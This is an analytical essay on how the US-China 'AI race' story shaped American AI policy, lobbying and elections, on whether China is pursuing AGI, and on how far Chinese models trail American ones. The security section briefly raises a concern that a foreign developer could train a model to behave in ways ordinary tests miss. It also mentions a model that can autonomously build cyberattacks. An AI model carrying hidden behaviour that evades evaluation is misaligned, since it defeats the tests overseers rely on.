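In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Marc Andreessen's firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

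Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about holding back innovation. The bill's opponents got the veto they wanted, but Newsom's explanation gives little reason to think that concern about competition with China decided it.

Speakers at Senate hearings had already used China in another argument against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. One speaker warned senators against adopting regulations like China's. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation would make America lose the race,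 because it implies that China regulates heavily.

### OpenAI's requests and the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). OpenAI's 15-page submission (2025), dated 13 March, mentions China more than 30 times, usually as "the PRC" or "the CCP". In the opening paragraph, OpenAI warns of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Transformer says that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal. This is true of the five main headings, though some of the smaller requests, such as broader tax-free savings accounts for job training, have no obvious connection with China.

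| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | A voluntary federal partnership, with members exempt from state rules on frontier models such as SB 1047 | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Chip exports | Keep Biden's system of three tiers of countries, but let more countries buy freely | China stays in the bottom tier, and allies ban Huawei's chips |
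| Copyright | Protect the right to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works without permission |
| Infrastructure | Tax credits, government purchase guarantees and faster permits | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the CCP |
| Government use | Quicker security approvals and custom models for national security | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its government and army |

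OpenAI made its most dramatic claim about copyright. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies had no fair use rights, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". The claim has some merit, because an American court can't do much about what a company in Hangzhou trains on. But American companies without fair use rights could still buy licences, so their disadvantage would depend on the price, which OpenAI did not estimate. At the time, the *New York Times* was suing OpenAI over whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

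The administration published its plan in July 2025 and declared in its opening line that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, approving data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and using more AI in government. Much of this matched OpenAI's list. In a letter that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased with the plan and recommended further steps.

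The resemblance is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than it appears. Trump had already made "global dominance" official policy in a January executive order, which OpenAI quoted at the top of its submission, so the company was partly repeating the administration's own language. OpenAI also didn't get everything it wanted. In May the administration scrapped the three-tier system that OpenAI had asked it to keep and revise. The plan also left out copyright, although Trump sided with the AI companies on that issue in a speech the day the plan was released. Anthropic, Google, think tanks and news publishers also made submissions, which Just Security compares.

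Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it describes one way American race talk could weaken the Chinese officials and researchers most inclined to be careful.

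### Sell China chips, or refuse?

Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to win an AI race, but they disagree about whether it should sell chips to China because they have different ideas of what winning would involve.

Anthropic's position, like that of Biden's officials, depends on AGI arriving fairly soon. If whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage, computing power in the next few years matters much more than whether Huawei makes excellent chips in 2035. Every advanced chip sold to China would then help a rival in the years that matter most. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

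Sacks has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", a judgment much harder to defend after the progress of 2026. If AGI isn't near, the main danger is that America loses customers. A ban on American chips forces Chinese AI companies to buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve its chips and later sell them worldwide. Sacks would therefore rather have Chinese AI running on American hardware. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

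Each company's argument suits its business. Nvidia would earn more from sales to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories that would be stronger with more chips. China's behaviour is a better test of Sacks's policy, which works only if China will accept dependence on American hardware. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it won't, whereas Chinese purchases of the best available American chips would have supported the policy.

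The Trump administration's record doesn't fit either theory well. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed the decision in July, and officials linked the reversal to negotiations over Chinese exports of rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent. These payments don't make the chips less useful to a rival or the buyer more dependent on America. Trade bargaining and money explain the terms better than either theory does.

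Policy moved back towards denying China advanced chips in November 2026. Since 19 November, a rule has required licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries instead of importing them. The rule is particularly hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because renting keeps Chinese developers on American hardware that someone else could switch off. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*.

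### The Senate vote and SB 53

The race argument failed most clearly in the debate over state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without the moratorium America would lose the AI arms race to China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

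The opponents included many Republicans who did not object to the goal of beating China. Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep laws protecting children and musicians, who are an important constituency in Tennessee. The vote count overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Still, the race argument could not hold a majority even with a Republican Congress, a sympathetic White House and an industry that wanted the measure.

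In September Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It relies mainly on disclosure and demands less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Fear of losing to China may have contributed to the weaker requirements, but the bill also drew on advice from a group of experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while campaigning for tighter chip controls, which shows that a company can believe in the race and still support regulation.

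Trump renewed his effort against state AI laws in December 2025, when he directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that overriding the states would "require an act of Congress".

### The order that Trump postponed

Events in May 2026 come closer to a test of cause and effect. The White House had drafted an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily show the government their new models before release. The version it sent to companies on Tuesday 19 May asked for certain frontier models at least 90 days in advance, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump was due to sign the order that Thursday afternoon, but he called off the ceremony that day, saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the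 way of that lead (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)).

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose the framework. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would turn into a licensing system and slow new models. Fortune adds that Sacks sees the contest with China as potentially existential.

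The timing supports the view that lobbying changed the decision, but it is less clear that the argument about China did. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and Nextgov's sources mentioned that several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony. Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) accepted the president's explanation that he feared weakening America's lead. All of these could have played a part, and a president who dislikes regulation has good reason to give a patriotic explanation for refusing it.

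Trump then signed an order after all. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported on 2 June that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The competition with China had not changed in the twelve days between his refusal and his signature, so it can't by itself explain both. The objectors seem to have won a much shorter review as well as the brief delay. Semafor reported that OpenAI, which had freely invoked the race with China in its own submission, had supported the original order.

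### Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the industry

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, has written a paper with three colleagues on how technology companies have used the race story. According to Transformer, which summarised the paper before publication, it is a historical rather than a statistical study. It traces the argument through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, industry papers and submissions to government, and compares it with what is known of Chinese policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues find that companies have used the same story to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. They think the story overstates how far China is racing, and they warn that it could become self-fulfilling.

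Some of the evidence concerns defence companies. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, which also pressed for more military spending on AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

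This is good evidence of who made the argument and who profited when governments acted on it. It is weaker evidence that the argument caused those actions, since the Pentagon would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved. The summary also gives far more attention to the argument's successes than to its failures, and leaves out the 99 to 1 Senate vote. The AI Now Institute, which regards the arms race story as an asset for American AI companies, says that government policy "ran parallel" to their lobbying. That cautious wording is about right for most of the decisions described here.

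Transformer declares several connections. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, and the journalist who wrote the summary are both co-authors of the paper. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) funds Transformer and supports the Tarbell Center, where that journalist is in residence. The foundation paid for fellows working on AI in Congress and federal agencies under Biden, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. It has therefore funded both institutions that helped shape Biden's race policy and journalism that criticises the race story. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe might welcome attacks on an argument against safety rules, but the article also criticises people and institutions the foundation has supported.

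### Advertising, influencers and elections

Companies also took the argument to the public. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". WIRED reported on a campaign that paid social media influencers to spread warnings about Chinese AI. People can discount a company's advertisement more easily, because they know who paid for it, than a message from someone they follow for other reasons.

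In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

The industry's side has accused China of manipulating the same debate. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". In June 2026 OpenAI reported that operations linked to China had taken part in American debates about AI. OpenAI can see misuse of its own products, so it may well have evidence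 that outsiders lack. But it also builds data centres and has an interest in discrediting their opponents. Foreign accounts often join arguments that Americans are already having. To show that these accounts had changed the debate, OpenAI would need evidence that many real people saw their posts and were persuaded. Americans also have their own reasons to oppose a data centre, such as their electricity bills.

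An analysis in Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections and that groups favouring AI safety did well, though AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The results show that $100 million and a warning about China were not enough to protect the industry in a bad year. They are only weak evidence about the race argument, though, because Democrats won both houses by wide margins and would have defeated many industry-backed candidates anyway.

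### Chinese models in American companies

Two weeks after the elections, the Republican chairmen of two House committees presented a new version of the race argument, in which China was winning customers inside the United States. Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their press release was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

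They found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, and neither it nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer.

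The chairmen compared the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sacks wants chip sales to make Chinese companies dependent on American technology in much the same way.

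But a downloaded model creates less dependence than a chip. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, where Alibaba can't switch them off, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. That would be inconvenient, but much easier than replacing the equipment on thousands of radio towers. The chairmen's argument is stronger about the future, because some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that had stopped looking for alternatives could then be left with an ageing model and few good replacements.

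The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American programme for open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Congress had already advanced a bill in September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

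### The security case

Officials who supported these policies had grounds beyond industry slogans. At a House hearing in April 2026, Moolenaar called the smuggling of advanced chips to China "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement" (Rosen, 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*). Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. The chairmen also cite an American laboratory's finding that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted access to in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

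Even some critics of the race story accept that such worries are sincere. The Asia Society's report on the race argues that American strategy is badly mistaken but says it reflects "genuine strategic concerns".

Even when a threat is real, the proposed remedy has to address it. Export licences directly address smuggling and remote access, whatever one thinks about AGI, while a ban on state laws about children and chatbots has almost nothing to do with either. The House report only partly meets this standard. Chinese control of a model is a good reason to keep it out of sensitive government work, because its developer could have trained it to behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. But Zhipu's model is also dangerous because anyone can download it and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful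 to a hacker, and the chairmen want American companies to build competitive open-weight models.

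## Whether China is racing to AGI

China's government wants to lead the world in AI, but its published plans barely mention AGI and focus on using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. The leaders of several Chinese AI companies, however, say openly that they want to build AGI. Americans who argue about whether "China" is racing often confuse the state with the companies, or assume that a Chinese official who mentions AGI means what Sam Altman means by it.

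### The government's plans

China's fullest AI strategy since 2017 is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or AI+. It explains how six areas of national life, from science and industry to public administration, should adopt AI, and it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The council wants the adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. That description makes the target sound harder to reach than it is, because the council counts AI-powered phones, computers and cars as smart devices, and people will buy many of those anyway.

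The council also tells officials to steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs, and to use AI agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. These instructions fit badly with a race to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, since systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work would threaten most jobs. VandeHei thinks Beijing isn't very worried about white-collar job losses, but he also reports that youth unemployment is 19 percent, and the government's next big plan repeatedly mentioned AI's effect on employment.

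Parts of AI+ would still help an AGI project. The council asks for research on basic theory, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But much of that research would also improve factory software, so these passages don't show what the council ultimately wants.

AGI appears in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026 and which sets priorities for the whole government until 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Only one clause concerns AGI, at the end of a sentence encouraging work on AI agents, robots and other technologies. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, translates it as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

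Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, considers this the plan's most novel statement on AI development. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), says that no major national policy document had mentioned AGI since a brief reference at a Politburo study session in 2023. But it also calls the wording deliberately cautious, because "exploring pathways" implies neither a date nor confidence in any particular method. The government's 2026 work report, released the same month, doesn't mention AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's collection that AGI was important enough to include in the five-year plan but not urgent enough to make the annual report.

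Readers disagreed about the tone of the five-year plan. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlighted its promise of "extraordinary measures". Chorzempa noticed military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and thought the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to accelerate it. These readings are compatible because the planners are aggressive about technology in general, especially about ending China's dependence on foreign chips, but say very little about AGI.

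### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" in the sense of "for general use". Transformer therefore suggests "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a more direct translation. Translators have produced noticeably different English versions of the clause in the five-year plan, 探索通用人工智能发展路径. One comes from a forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

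| Source | English version of the clause |
|---|---|
| EUCLERA | "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |
| *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

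An American may take "AGI" to mean a machine that decides the fate of nations and "general-purpose AI" to mean a versatile office assistant. The word "actively" has no counterpart in the Chinese clause, and it makes the government sound more eager.

Still, the translation doesn't show what the planners meant. Chinese researchers who are trying to match human intelligence use the same term, and it appears in the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The two countries' definitions may also be closer than the translations suggest. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on a visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". OpenAI's charter has a very similar definition.

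The bigger difference is in what people expect to happen after AGI is built. Someone can want to build it without believing that the first to do so wins everything. The Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories regard AGI as one long-term goal among several. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans have a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discussion.

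### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage in which he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead keep their advantage indefinitely. He disputes the claim that China is already acting on this idea.

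In a September 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. It was unclear whether China's top leaders even wanted AGI. The two writers found no sign of major state investment in anything like a Manhattan Project, and thought the real race to AGI was between American companies.

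Other specialists have reached similar conclusions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time, and that AI+ continues this approach. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as robots and cars.

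In the Asia Society report on the race, Alvin Graylin compares the United States and China to players in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. In his view, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by spreading AI through its economy. The comparison works only if one country can't build superintelligence alone, and Americans who want to race believe the United States can.

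China's use of computing power also gives little sign of a race. A government racing to AGI would probably gather its best chips in a few places for enormous training runs, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. The five-year plan does call for a form of pooling, though. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's collection that a National Unified Computing Power Network will send work to data centres with spare capacity. That should reduce waste, but spare capacity scattered across the country is much less useful for a frontier training run, which needs many thousands of closely connected chips.

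The plan's feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters are closer to what an AGI project would need. But they are only studies, while American companies have been building clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private investment in AI at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much. These figures leave out state support, which is important in China. DigiChina's collection mentions banks that aim to increase lending to innovative firms by about 30 percent, and subsidies that have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres with Chinese chips. But such support would have to be extraordinarily large to close the gap. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

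Low spending is better evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI than that Chinese companies are not. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, including its initial public offering, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A company with so much less money may have the same goal but be looking for a cheaper way to reach it, as DeepSeek was.

### The case that China is racing

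Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has publicly said that he wants to create AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called AGI his company's primary objective, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly pursuing superintelligence. Zhipu's leaders say they want AGI too. In January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), the speakers included Zhipu's founder, the head of Moonshot, and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

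Some of this talk is marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as being all about bubbles, and treats "AGI" there as a business buzzword. But the people on stage at AGI-Next run or work for some of China's strongest labs, and there is no good reason to take Altman's stated goal seriously and ignore theirs.

CSET, the research centre that counted race language in American news, warns in *Wuhan's AI Development* that Americans who look only for data and chips may miss other routes to AGI, such as better algorithms or a different kind of system. In 2021 AI scientists in Beijing proposed combining large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. CSET says that a version of this approach, known as embodied AI, is being tested in Wuhan, with plans to extend it nationwide. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing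 Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, both think that true AGI will have to act in the physical world.

If CSET is right, the usual evidence that China prefers diffusion to AGI becomes much less convincing, because robots in a factory would be doing useful work and also collecting the experience that an AGI needs. The state is paying attention to embodied AI, which the five-year plan lists with quantum technology and nuclear fusion among the industries of the future. But a government interested only in productivity would also buy robots, particularly in a country whose population has shrunk for four years in a row. CSET would need evidence that officials are funding embodied AI in order to reach AGI.

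In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025, a "Believer" makes the wider case by pointing out that China's leaders have been committed to AI for at least a decade and have set up large investment funds. That is true, but it's evidence only of a commitment to AI in general. The opposing "Skeptic" doubts that the leaders are focused on AGI or in a hurry to reach it.

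The state could adopt the companies' goal quickly. Graylin accepts that it can direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, though he stresses that Chinese laboratories compete fiercely and that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's work before January 2025. The state has already pushed some laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips. By mid-2026 DeepSeek was partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society's report from Shanghai, and investors expected the government to guarantee its future. China also has a precedent for a crash programme in "Two bombs, one satellite", which gave it nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. Xi Jinping has praised that style of mobilisation, though he hasn't applied it to AGI.

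A programme could also be secret. Rendall and colleagues note that today's rivalry lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but a well-hidden project would leave few public traces. Hiding one would be difficult, because it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips and many of its best researchers, and people would notice if those researchers stopped publishing. China's military does want AI, and Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare. But drones and better targeting don't require AGI, so this is evidence of an arms race in AI rather than a race to AGI.

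### Lack of will or lack of chips?

Much of China's behaviour would look the same if its leaders wanted AGI but couldn't get the hardware. Chan says that export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in computing power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to rely entirely on scaling, given how few advanced chips they have. People who can't carry out the biggest training runs have good reason to talk about efficiency and adoption instead.

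The companies do seem to want more chips, judging by Liang's complaint about American bans and the Nvidia hardware that Chinese laboratories have rented abroad. But the government limited imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers. So a shortage of chips seems to be holding the companies back, while the state has other priorities. The decision to limit imports would be hard to explain if China's leaders believed AGI was two or three years away and that the winner would keep a permanent advantage.

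It is less clear why China's leaders don't act as if they believed this. Their advisers may have doubted that AGI was near, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in 2025. Or the leaders may care more about growth, employment and political control, whatever they think of AGI's prospects. Doubts about AGI should fade as models improve, and Chinese policy might then change quickly, whereas the other priorities could last much longer.

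### After the American advances of 2026

American models improved so much in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview in April and GPT-6 Astra in September, that Chinese statements from that summer and autumn are an early test of whether China is racing to AGI.

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* called it his biggest speech on AI yet. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) described his presence as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. But Xi supported open-source AI, and *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reported him saying that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI's development. He was speaking to an international audience and had reason to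 sound cooperative, so the speech is weak evidence of what he says in private.

State media had not adopted the American idea of a finish line either. In September, *A vision for AI development* (2026), in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, compared AI to steam power, electricity and the internet, as China's main economic planning agency had done earlier in the *People's Daily*. Countries gain from these technologies by using them widely, no matter who invents them.

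The sharpest warning came from Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency. He said in September that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and could threaten the country's political and ideological security. VandeHei takes this as a sign that the regime is most worried about AI turning people against it. Fear of foreign AI could eventually become a reason for China to race, but it is also a reason to keep powerful models under tight control at home.

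None of these statements makes AGI a national goal. In October, Rendall and colleagues still thought that only Washington was promoting the story of a race to superintelligence, though they warned that Beijing might feel compelled to join such a race if the story took hold. The American advances seem to have made AI more important to China's leaders without obviously changing what they want from it. This is some evidence that doubts about AGI were not the only reason for their caution. But a few months is a short time for a government to revise a five-year plan, and it might not announce the change.

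A shift toward racing would probably show first in how Beijing treats China's best models. A government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to let companies give their most advanced work to its rivals, yet Moonshot let anyone download K3, and the state-owned *Global Times* celebrated it as the largest open model in the world. In *Kimi and Xi*, ChinaTalk's analysts considered what might come next, including restricted release, as in Anthropic's programme for Mythos, and full nationalisation of the laboratories. Beijing might also limit foreign access to its best models to protect Chinese companies' profits or to keep dangerous tools from hackers. Such limits would be much stronger evidence of a race if the government also began building giant clusters and let its laboratories buy all the American chips they could get.

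## How far Chinese models trail American ones

For most of 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to researchers who measured the gap in time. The range in headlines was much wider. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed". *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) and Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covered the report in April. Two weeks later CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, put China's best model eight months behind.

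Reports about the gap continued to conflict for the rest of the year. That summer, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cited a calculation by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 6 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the firm's newer figure of about 3 percent. But in December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that every Chinese model had dropped out of the top ten of a widely used ranking.

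These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because they measure different things.

| Source | Period | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Scores combined from many tests | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | The same index, open-weight models against closed ones | 4 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Votes by users on pairs of answers | 2.7% |
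| CAISI | April 2026 | Tests in five subjects, some of them non-public | 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Next Web | June 2026 | "Top AI benchmarks" | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | After September 2026 | Model performance | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, in Huxiu | December 2026 | Nine tests, mostly of long tasks | 18 points out of 100 |

### Counting in months

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models have trailed American ones on each day since 2023. It takes the best Chinese score so far on its index and finds the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. In December 2025, when the data end, the lag was about eight months because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's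 o3, released that April.

A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops. Anyone who measures it just after a Chinese release will get a small number. An American breakthrough usually makes no immediate difference, because the best Chinese model still matches the same earlier American one.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese companies will need to match today's best American model. It matters more to anyone worried about a breakthrough, but nobody can measure it in advance.

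For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models on the index were Chinese, so this was close to a comparison of Chinese and American models. The average lag was four months, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of seven because Epoch AI had also changed the rule for catching up. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Under this rule, a model that is probably slightly worse can count as level. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

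Open-weight models don't seem to have been catching up. Epoch AI's earlier study found that they lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap averaged 8 points in early 2026, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

A 2026 report by the think tank CNAS put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones, a range wide enough to include nearly all of these estimates. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) presented the report in Chinese translation.

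### What 2.7 percent means

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena, a website where people read two models' answers to a question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, it should win this share of their comparisons, leaving out ties:

share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

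In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The rating formula predicts that a model with a 39-point lead will win about 56 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

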